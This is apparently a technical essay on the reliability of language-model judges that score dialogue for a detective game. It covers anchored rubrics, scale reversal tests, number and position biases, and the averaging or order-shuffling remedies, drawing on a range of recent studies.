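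Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, varied the rubrics used to score student essays and instruction-following tests. Adding context and three scored examples, and asking about each criterion in a separate prompt, usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to human scores. On word choice in one set of essays, its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.55. The Llama model gained mainly from the separate prompts, and adding the examples and context lowered its agreement with people on word choice. More complicated rubrics tended to lower agreement, though the study did not test dialogue.

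The newest of these experiments did include dialogue and used current judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the original rating guidelines for news summaries, medical conversations and one of Mehri and Eskenazi's dialogue collections. An editing model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is full agreement), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For the dialogue, the correlation with human ratings was 0.730 before the rewriting and 0.735 after.

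The editing model had no human ratings, so it could choose a clear meaning that the human raters never had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find an unclear clause, then using a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what it should mean. These studies support using short anchors with examples chosen by someone who knows the material. Extra wording from a model may make the judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human ratings.

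Han and Kim also found that negative wording can cause scoring errors. One medical criterion passed a response only if it did not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had failed, then marked the criterion as met. The reversed hallucination scale in *The Interview* could cause the same error, and renaming it "consistency" would remove the reversal.

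### A scale for a suspect's replies

Suppose the player says to Sarah: "Your keycard opened the archive at 9:40. What were you doing there?" In this invented case file, Sarah went to return a folder, met the victim there and killed him. Her profile marks the meeting and the murder as secret and adds that she tends to shift blame to Mark. A first draft of a scale for relevance might be:

1. The reply comes from something other than the suspect.
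2. The suspect speaks, but does not take up the question.
3. The suspect answers the question, and the answer matches the case file.
4. As for 3, and the answer uses this suspect's own relationships or motives.

These anchors are observable because a reader can point to the words that decide the score, which would not be possible with "Sounds like Sarah." People and judges tend to agree less when they score vague qualities. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the correlation between their scores was only 0.14 for deference, far lower than for guardedness, a pattern the paper calls a concreteness gradient. The best level should also keep the highest number, since *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that reversing the numbers can change a judge's verdicts.

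The reply "People here work late all the time" ignores the keycard and the archive, so it gets a 2. "I was putting a folder back" is true but incomplete, and anyone could say it, so it gets a 3. A lie such as "I lent Mark my card on Monday. He's forever losing his" is harder to score. It addresses the question, which rules out a 2, but it doesn't match the case file, which rules out a 3 or a 4. No anchor fits, and a strict judge might well give it a 2, the same score as the first reply.

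Yet the lie is the best of the three replies. It deals with the evidence, protects Sarah's secret and shifts the blame to her lover. Rahmati and Zhao treat this kind of convincing resistance as a basic requirement of detective games, because it forces the player to look for clues. The level 3 anchor is at fault because it mixes relevance with truth. Truth belongs on the separate scale for contradictions, along with a list of the lies each character may tell. If level 3 requires only that the suspect answer, lie about, deny or refuse to discuss the point, the lie gets a 4 and the other two scores stay the same.

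With this repair, "I killed him there, because he'd found out about Mark and me" would also get a 4, since it deals with the point and uses Sarah's relationships. The scale therefore has to penalize giving away a secret. Whether something is still secret depends on how far the player has got, so the judge's prompt needs to include the current phase. In Rahmati and Zhao's game, for example, the confession became available only after the fourth phase.

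Their logs suggest one more change. A player who was questioning the suspect, Adrian, pretended to be someone called Rachel, and the single-model version of Adrian played along as if he were no longer in an interrogation room. The draft's first anchor would miss this, because Adrian is still the one speaking. A revised scale covers all these cases:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply does not come from this suspect under questioning. For example, the speaker offers help like a chatbot or greets the detective as a friend. |
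| 2 | The suspect stays in the scene but misses the specific point the player raised, or gives away a fact that is still secret. |
| 3 | The suspect deals with the point by answering, lying, denying or refusing, but any suspect in the case could have said it. |
| 4 | As for 3, and the reply uses a relationship, motive or habit from this suspect's profile. |

A judge might still give a 4 to any line that mentions Mark. A small version of Smith and Kendall's test can expose such weaknesses before anyone uses the scale. The developer gives two colleagues a dozen unscored replies and asks each to match them to the anchors. Where they disagree, the anchors need rewriting.

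### Why variation needs two replies

Figueiredo and Elumeze define variation as a property of a pair of replies. Variation is low between Sarah's lie about the keycard and "Mark borrowed my card at the start of the week", because both replies make the same claim, but it is high between her lie and "I was putting a folder back". The same lie appears in both pairs, so the lie alone cannot determine the score.

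Let d(x, y) be the variation between replies x and y, and suppose a judge could find it from x alone, as a score v(x). Then v(x) would have to equal d(x, y) for every possible y, including an exact copy of x, for which variation is at its minimum. Every reply would therefore get the minimum score, and the scale would measure nothing. A judge that sees only one reply at a time and still gives different replies different scores must be rating some other quality, perhaps how unusual each line is.

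To score variation, the judge needs both replies in one prompt and must return one score for the pair, so the anchors must describe pairs. A 1 could mean the same claim in nearly the same words; a 2, the same claim in different words; a 3, a different claim with the same tactic, such as two lies that each blame Mark; and a 4, a different claim and a different tactic, such as a lie and a refusal to answer. A high score can also indicate a problem. If Sarah says in one reply that she lent Mark her card and in the other that she used it herself, the difference adds variety across two playthroughs, but within one playthrough it is a contradiction that the player may mistake for a clue.

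## Whether judges follow the anchors or the numbers

Anchored scales rest on the assumption that each number is only a label for the description beside it. If a judge decides that Sarah's lie about the keycard draws on a motive from her profile, it should choose the anchor that describes this, whether the rubric labels it 4, 1 or D.

People don't fully meet this standard themselves. *Rating scales* reports three experiments with 1,155 people, some of whom rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose 0 to 5, but when they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the same six positions, now numbered −5 to 0. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, explain that negative numbers made the low end look like the opposite of success, not just its absence. People used the numbers to interpret vague labels. An anchor for every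 level should make this unnecessary, and researchers have now tested whether it does for language models.

### The scale-reversal test

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* describes an experiment with seven judges and five benchmarks. Each judge scored the same texts three times at a temperature of 0:

1. The judge used an ordinary rubric, in which 5 meant excellent and 1 very poor.
2. It used the same rubric again, which showed how often it repeated its own scores.
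3. It used a reversed rubric, in which 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. The criteria stayed the same.

The researchers then mapped each reversed score s back to the ordinary direction:

s' = (min + max) − s

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score s converts to 6 − s, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5. After this conversion, a judge that follows the descriptions gets the same score as in the first pass. A judge that gives a 4 in both directions gets a 4 from the first pass and a 2 from the second.

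Some scores would have changed without any reversal, because judges do not always repeat themselves even at temperature 0. The researchers therefore calculated a deficit:

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

A_floor is the share of texts that got the same score in both ordinary passes. A_flip is the share that got the same score in the first pass and, after mapping back, in the reversed pass. Two judges show why the subtraction matters. They scored news summaries from a benchmark called SummEval:

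| Judge | A_floor | A_flip | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

(The second deficit comes from unrounded shares.) For Gemma, reversing the numbers changed about 17 more scores in every hundred than rerunning the same rubric did. For GPT-5.4, it changed only about four more. The two judges have almost the same A_flip, but their deficits differ because Gemma repeated nearly all its scores when the rubric stayed the same. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges by A_flip and sixth by the deficit.

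Across the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks, the deficit was positive in 34 and zero in the other. In 30 pairs it exceeded 0.02, the margin the researchers allowed for ordinary noise. The largest deficit was 0.333, for Gemma on MT-Bench, where the scale had ten levels and exact agreement was harder to reach. On the five-level scales, the largest was 0.249, for GPT-4o-mini on SummEval. Larger models did not always have smaller deficits. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters had a larger deficit than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

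The results for the three proprietary judges are less certain. On RewardBench, one of the five benchmarks, all their agreement rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each scored only about 60 responses. If so, GPT-5.4's deficit of 0.017 there comes from one response.

Extra noise from the reversed rubric explains little of the deficit. To check whether that rubric was harder to apply consistently, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini repeat the reversed pass on part of SummEval. The model repeated 90.2% of its scores with the ordinary rubric and 86.6% with the reversed one, but its scores in the two directions matched only 65.0% of the time. The deficit is 25.2 percentage points when measured against the ordinary rubric's repeat rate and 23.4 when measured against the average of the two repeat rates.

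Position in the list is harder to rule out. If a rubric lists the scores from 1 to 5, swapping the descriptions moves the best one from last to first. Some of the deficit could therefore come from a preference for certain positions, which *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found in several judges.

The test also does not show which direction gives better scores. On an ordinary scale, high numbers go with good descriptions, so a judge that relies partly on the numbers may still choose the right anchor. It is more likely to choose the wrong one when the number and the scale's name suggest opposite things, as on the hallucination scale in *The Interview*.

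### Which criteria suffer most

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which measures whether a summary matches its source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a text against something outside it. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, BiGGen-Bench, where grounding had the smallest average deficit. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, was among the three worst capabilities for six judges.

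There are exceptions. GPT-5.4 had its largest SummEval deficit on consistency, and safety was one of the most affected capabilities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit. In dialogue, repeatability also varies with the criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* reports reliability of 0.70 to 0.87 for the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of conversations, but only 0.34 to 0.53 for whether a reply was understandable, so a developer has to test each scale separately. Relevance to role needs particular attention because it depends on what a suspect knows and wants to hide.

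The same research group found a similar split when it changed the range of numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, without anchors, and converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. On tasks that called for judgment, such as writing, an average of 19.9% of scores differed by more than ten points from those on a 0–5 scale, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

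Some ranges changed the scores far more than others. With a range from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of scores moved by more than ten points, but with 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. A bias toward round numbers could explain the difference. If the judge gives a perfect answer 7.0 instead of 7.2, the score converts to 80 out of 100.

More detailed criteria may not solve the problem. Jo and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, rate political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature of a scale, such as its range, shifted scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. A rubric that split each quality into parts did not reduce these shifts. The shifts were largest for toxicity, the only one of the three qualities that, like hallucination, runs from none to a lot. Some of the movement may be random variation, since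 the models did not run at temperature 0.

### Averaging both directions

As a remedy, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* proposes scoring each text twice, once with the scale reversed, then mapping the reversed score back to the original scale and averaging the two.

Averaging the ordinary and reversed scores completely removes one kind of error. Suppose a text deserves a score of q on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge always gives a number that is too high by b. The ordinary score is q + b. The reversed score is (6 − q) + b, which maps back to q − b, so the average of the two is q.

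If the judge instead favors a particular number, averaging only moves the problem. Suppose its scores drift a fraction k of the way towards 4:

- ordinary score: (1 − k)q + 4k
- reversed score, mapped back: (1 − k)q + 2k
- average: (1 − k)q + 3k

The averaged scores now drift towards 3. Better texts still score higher, but the gaps between them shrink.

Judges seem to have favorite numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models for random numbers within the scoring range and measured how far the results were from an even spread. They then made the favored numbers less likely when the same models acted as judges. The average Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity, though most of the second gain came from one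 Llama model that had performed very badly at first. The correlation barely changed for the helpfulness of chatbot responses. Unlike averaging, the method needs the judge's probability for each possible score.

Averaging both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, though usually by very little. On SummEval, the rank correlation between Gemma's scores and human ratings rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the three benchmarks that involve choosing the better of two responses, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations.

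But any second pass can reduce noise, so the fair comparison is with two passes in the same direction. The researchers compared these for the four open-weight judges, and mixing directions never clearly beat both two ordinary passes and two reversed passes in any of the 20 combinations. On RewardBench, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary passes, but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed passes, so most of that gain seems to come from the reversed rubric itself. Averaging the two directions does not reliably make a judge more accurate, and the best reason to do it is that the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of direction.

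### Letters, Roman numerals and scored references

Li and colleagues changed the names of the levels without reversing them. They used letters from E to A or Roman numerals from i to v in place of 1 to 5. In other prompts they kept the digits and listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order. They also tried adding a reference answer with a score of 5. The flip rate is the share of responses whose score differed from the one under the ordinary prompt. For GPT-4o, it was:

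| Change to the prompt | Flip rate across benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 20–24% |
| Levels in random order | 19–28% |
| Letters | 18–20% |
| Roman numerals | 16–23% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 46% |

The reference answer had the largest effect on GPT-4o. Unlike the other changes, it gives the judge new information about what a good answer contains. It also generally improved agreement with human scores. But when Li and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 or either of two Qwen3 models a reference with a lower score, from 1 to 4, the judge tended to give other responses a similar score.

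The largest flip rate in the study came from writing the score labels as Roman numerals, which changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT-Bench. The same change affected 28% to 31% of its scores on the other benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a notation safe for one set of texts will be safe for another.

These flip rates are not directly comparable with the reversal deficits, because Li and colleagues did not subtract the changes that would occur if the judge ran again on the same prompt. In the reversal study, rerunning judges at temperature 0 changed between 2% and 36% of their scores, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o's 16% flip rate with Roman numerals may therefore include a good deal of noise. Most of its changes were also small. When a new order or notation changed a score, the score moved by 1.0 to 1.3 levels on average, calculated by dividing the average movement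 across all scores by the flip rate.

### When a stable correlation is enough

The scores often still track human ratings, and a developer might argue that none of this matters as long as they do. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.567 under the ordinary prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 after the changes in order and notation, even though up to 24% of the individual scores had changed.

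This reply is sound if the developer only wants to know which of two prompts produces better dialogue on average. The judge must score both sets of lines with the same rubric, on enough lines for small errors to even out, and the errors must affect both prompts about equally. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges and people often ranked a voice agent's qualities in the same order while disagreeing about the absolute scores. But that study compared averages, which agree more closely than scores for single conversations.

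A stable correlation is not enough if a team uses a pass mark. If the team rewrites every line that scores below 3, a one-level shift in the scores changes which lines it rewrites, even if the order of the lines stays the same. The correlation also doesn't help the team interpret a single line's score, or compare this month's scores with older ones from a different rubric.

Two sets of scores can also match human ratings equally well without matching each other. If their Pearson correlations with human ratings are r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be as low as r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)). On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.615 when the levels were listed in the ordinary order and 0.623 when the list was reversed, so the correlation between the two sets could be as low as −0.23. The real figure must be much higher, since 76% of the scores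 stayed the same, but we could not know that from the correlations with human ratings alone. Those correlations also depend on who the raters are, as Narayanan found with experts and crowdworkers.

With small judges, changing the numbers may weaken even the correlation with human ratings. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) reports that when a five-level scale for the coherence of summaries was moved from 1–5 to 2–6, the Spearman correlation between Qwen2.5-14B's scores and human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Reversing a scale can also change how a judge ranks whole systems. In the reversal study, GPT-4o-mini ranked four systems on BiGGen-Bench with the scale in each direction, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.29.

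### Testing a hallucination scale

On the hallucination scale in *The Interview*, a 4 means the fewest contradictions. A judge that relies on the scale's name and numbers instead of its anchors could assume that a higher score means more hallucination, and give a 1 to a reply with no contradictions and a 4 to one that contradicts the case file.

Models have trouble with a similar reversal in questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), 56 models answered questionnaires in which agreeing with some items indicated more of a trait and agreeing with others indicated less. The two kinds of item produced different profiles of the same model, and negative wording did not explain the difference. The parallel is loose because those models were describing themselves, not judging dialogue.

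If a judge reads the scale backwards for a share p of replies, a reply that deserves q gets 5 − q in those cases. Its expected score is:

(1 − p)q + p(5 − q) = (1 − 2p)q + 5p

The measured difference between two prompt designs is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2p. With p at 0.2, a true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and with p at 0.5 it disappears. This may be one reason Figueiredo and Elumeze found a negligible difference in hallucination between designs that differed in consistency.

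The published figures make frequent errors of this kind unlikely. Suppose every reply from the JSON-plus-retrieval design deserved a 4. To produce the reported average of 3.17, the judge would have to have scored 28% of them as 1s. The standard deviation would then be about 1.3, or 0.95 after averaging pairs of independent scores, but the reported value is 0.42. The high-constraint prompt's standard deviation of 0.75 is more consistent with occasional reversals.

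Two extra passes would help show whether the judge follows the anchors or the numbers. In the first, the judge scores all 240 responses again with the same prompt. In the second, it scores them with the anchors reversed, so that 1 means no contradictions, and a script converts each score s back to the original scale as 5 − s. If the two ordinary passes agree on 228 responses, and the ordinary and reversed passes agree on 180, the deficit is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, or 48 more disagreements than repetition alone produced.

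The individual scores show where to look. These examples are invented:

| Reply | First pass | Repeat | Reversed pass | Mapped back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I was putting a folder back." | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | The judge follows the anchors |
| "Ask Mark about that." | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | The judge keeps the number and ignores its new meaning |
| "I don't remember the time." | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Ordinary noise |
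| "I lent Mark my card on Monday." | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | The judge consistently treats a planned lie as a contradiction |

A four-level scale is useful because no score maps to itself when the scale is reversed. If the judge gives the same number in both directions, its assessment has changed. On a five-level scale, a 3 stays a 3, so a judge that gave almost everything a 3 would pass the test without using the anchors.

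The last row shows an error that reversal can't detect, because the judge misunderstands the criterion in the same way each time. The wording of the top anchor can cause another such error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges and human raters interpreted absolute phrases such as "entirely accurate" differently. One judge seldom chose the top level on a scale where raters often did. On another scale, five judges all chose the top level for some responses that people had scored one level lower. "No contradictions" is just as absolute, and it means the same thing whether it is numbered 1 or 4.

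A judge could also pass by scoring general quality and ignoring contradictions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge uses the criterion by reversing the meaning of medical criteria while keeping the pass and fail labels. The judge, a small and old model called Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a response that never mentions a drug fails whether the criterion requires recommending the drug or advising against it.

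For *The Interview*, planting errors in the Interviewer's lines would be simpler, since the Interviewer has no reason to lie. If Sarah's keycard opened the archive at 9:40 in the case file, the developer can change the time in a correct line to 8:40 and check that the line's score falls.

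## Position bias and what shuffling repairs

Figueiredo and Elumeze randomised the prompts as one of their precautions against judge bias. Shuffling guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. The bias is easiest to see in pairwise comparison. Suppose a judge compares two of Sarah's replies about the keycard, the lie that she lent it to Mark and the admission that she was putting a folder back. If the judge prefers whichever reply comes first, swapping them reverses the verdict, although neither reply has changed.

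### How strong the bias is

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an early and extreme example in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3% when first and 23.8% when second. Both judges showed this bias despite an instruction in the prompt not to let the order affect their judgment.

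The bias was much weaker when one answer was clearly better. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46% of questions comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% of those comparing Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality and only weakly on length. A game developer usually compares two prompts for the same character, so the replies will often be close in quality, and order affects the verdict most in such cases.

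Newer judges differ widely in how often the order of the options changes their verdict. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The verdict depended on the order for 142 pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 329 with GPT-4o-mini and 908 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second.

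A different paper with the main title *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible. For five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the share of verdicts for the first answer exceeded the share for the second by at most 0.04. But the two answers in each pair were identical and the judge could declare a tie, so it only had to notice that the texts matched. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also called identical answers a tie every time, yet they had a strong position bias when the answers were only similar.

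### Summaries of equal length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more demanding test. Four models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Because judges often prefer longer texts, each model had to revise its summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries, with every pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and so reversed their preference, on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

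Zarei and colleagues ran the comparison with the article before the summaries and again with the article after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary twice on 52% of pairs and the second summary twice on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

A team therefore can't look up which position a model favours and correct for it. A dialogue prompt contains a case file in place of the article, and moving the case file could reverse the bias. The bias can also differ between studies of the same model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in Zhang and colleagues' test, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first reply won on 21 of 29 questions.

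A judge can reverse many of its preferences when the summaries swap places without favouring either position overall. When the article came last in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orderings on 11.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 12.3%. It therefore reversed its preference on almost a quarter of the pairs, but about equally in each direction. Some of this is ordinary variation, since the same judge changed about 15% of its verdicts when given an identical prompt again.

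### Random order, both orders and ties

Suppose replies A and B are equally good, and the judge picks the reply shown first 65% of the time. The table applies when the judge's verdicts in separate calls are independent.

| Procedure | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always comes first | 65% | 35% | – |
| Random order | 50% | 50% | – |
| Both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie | 22.75% | 22.75% | 54.5% |

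The case in the first row can happen by accident, for example if a script always puts the old prompt's reply before the new one's. The old prompt then seems better only because of its position, and collecting more replies makes the false result look more certain.

Random order turns the bias into noise. A wins 65% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, so if it comes first half the time, its expected share of wins is 50%. In 100 comparisons, A's total can still vary by chance from about 40 to 60, and each verdict depends on the order as much as before. Random order therefore works for comparing two prompts over many replies, but it doesn't help an editor decide which of two lines to keep.

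Judging each pair in both orders cancels the bias and also measures it. In the example, the judge picks the reply shown first both times on 0.65² = 42.25% of pairs and the reply shown second both times on 0.35² = 12.25%. The difference is 30 percentage points, the same as the gap between 65% and 35%. The total conflict rate, 54.5%, is much less informative, because a judge that chose by tossing a fair coin would contradict itself on 50% of pairs without favouring either position.

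If one reply is better, a single order cannot separate its quality from its position. Zhang and colleagues express this with log-odds, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's:

- A first: 2θ + 2β
- B first: 2θ − 2β

Suppose the log-odds that the judge prefers response A are θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when A comes second, where θ is A's advantage in quality and β is the judge's preference for the first position. Results from one order can't separate θ from β. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds is θ and half the difference is β. If A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so θ and β are both about 0.69. Without position bias, A would win 67% of the time.

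A very strong position bias can hide a real difference between replies even when their order is randomized. Zhang and colleagues estimated β at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By their formula, a reply that should win 67% of comparisons would win 2% in first place and 99.5% in second, or 50.7% on average. A team would need more than 40,000 randomly ordered comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting such a small advantage. If the judge saw each pair in both orders, about 1,000 pairs would be enough, because most verdicts that merely follow position would cancel out. Switching to a less biased judge would still be more sensible.

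Zheng and colleagues recommended counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. This is cautious but discards information when the judge strongly prefers A in one order and barely prefers B in the other. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before picking a winner. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small judge, accuracy on one benchmark of known preferences rose from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counted as half right. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

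Swapping seems to bring verdicts slightly closer to human ones. In the 2023 study, Wang, Li and colleagues compared six judgments in one order with three in each order. On only 80 questions, GPT-4's accuracy against human verdicts was 60.9% with one order and 62.5% with both, and ChatGPT's was 55.6% and 58.7%. Soumik tested swapping with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The clearest gain was 4.7 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

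A third remedy is to let the judge declare a tie, so it doesn't have to choose by position when two replies seem equal. A tie option also makes the results easier to interpret. If a judge has to choose and the result is 50–50, the replies may be equally good in every scene, or each may be clearly better in half of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases, however many there are.

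But a tie option can make verdicts less consistent. Zarei and colleagues counted a disagreement if the judge reversed its preference or declared a tie in only one order. Adding the option to the ordinary prompt increased disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but on another 26.4% it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

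The option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared them and gave separate verdicts on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the option and the analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with the same four-criterion prompt without them. The improvement over ordinary practice was smaller, because that prompt was usually less consistent than a simple forced-choice question about which summary was better. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was higher with the whole procedure (36.0%) than with the simple question (28.0%).

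Much of the added consistency came from ties. With both changes, judges returned a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the summaries may have been equally good or the judges may have missed real differences. A team that allows ties should report how often the judge picked the same winner in both orders, because a judge that always returned a tie would count as perfectly consistent.

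### What order means when the judge scores one reply

In pointwise scoring, a script usually sends each reply to the judge in a separate call. The judge has no memory of earlier calls, so a reply's place in the queue does not itself affect its score. Shuffling helps only if something changes during the run, such as the provider updating the model after the judge has scored one design's replies but before it scores the other's.

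Shuffling matters when several replies share a prompt, as when a developer has the judge score ten at once to save money. The judge can then compare each reply with the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested several ways of having GPT-4o rank a list of texts. Asking directly for the whole ranking gave the most accurate results but also the most position bias.

If GPT-4o scored each of the 240 responses from *The Interview* in a separate prompt, randomising their order made no difference. Order could still affect the variation score, because scoring variation requires two responses in one prompt. The judge should give a pair the same variation score in both orders, and if it doesn't, the team can average the two scores.

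### The position of a score in the rubric

A judge that sees only one reply still has to choose from a list of score levels. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (February 2026, since revised) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question with the score levels as its options. The researchers tested six open-weight judges on 2,816 items, including chatbot answers, short stories and news summaries.

Position bias is hard to detect in a rubric because judges use some scores more than others. If a judge gives many 4s and level 4 always comes fourth, the replies may deserve their scores, or the judge may favour the fourth line. The researchers separated these explanations with balanced permutations. For a five-level rubric, they used ten orders: 1-2-3-4-5, its reverse, and the four other rotations of each, such as 2-3-4-5-1. Each number kept its description. Across the ten orders, every score appears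 twice in every position, so a judge that follows the descriptions will choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives.

The judges did not all favour the same end of the list. On the news summaries, they chose the first and last positions this often:

| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
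| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. Larger models were not always less biased, as the two Gemma models show.

The rubric's order can also change which text ranks first. The researchers ranked four candidate texts per prompt by score, first using the rubric in its usual order and then using the average over the balanced orders. The top-ranked text changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it changed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, because texts that receive the same whole-number score from a single order can differ when ten scores are averaged.

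Averaging over the balanced orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, and never clearly reduced it. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement, and five gave 87%. Ten repetitions of the usual order gave only 8%, so the improvement came almost entirely from changing the order rather than from asking more often.

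Changes to the prompt's wording were less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options barely changed the bias, and asking it to check the options step by step reduced it by about 8%. Writing the levels as a paragraph instead of a list increased the bias by about a fifth. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it the most, by about a third.

The researchers also tried rubrics with two, three and nine levels, but not four. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels.

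### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, their order also affects the scores. The researchers moved each criterion through every position in the list, using six criteria for stories and four for summaries. Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. For example, Qwen3.5-9B scored the engagement of stories 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The largest gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

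If *The Interview*'s judge scored variation, relevance and hallucination in one prompt, the order of the criteria could have raised or lowered each average. Both designs would have had the same order, so this alone probably doesn't explain the differences between them. Comparing one scale with another would still be risky, for instance to conclude that the characters were more consistent than relevant. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids the problem, and Huynh and colleagues found that separate prompts also usually brought scores closer to human ones. If separate calls cost too much, the team can vary the order of the criteria.

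### Balanced orders for a four-level scale

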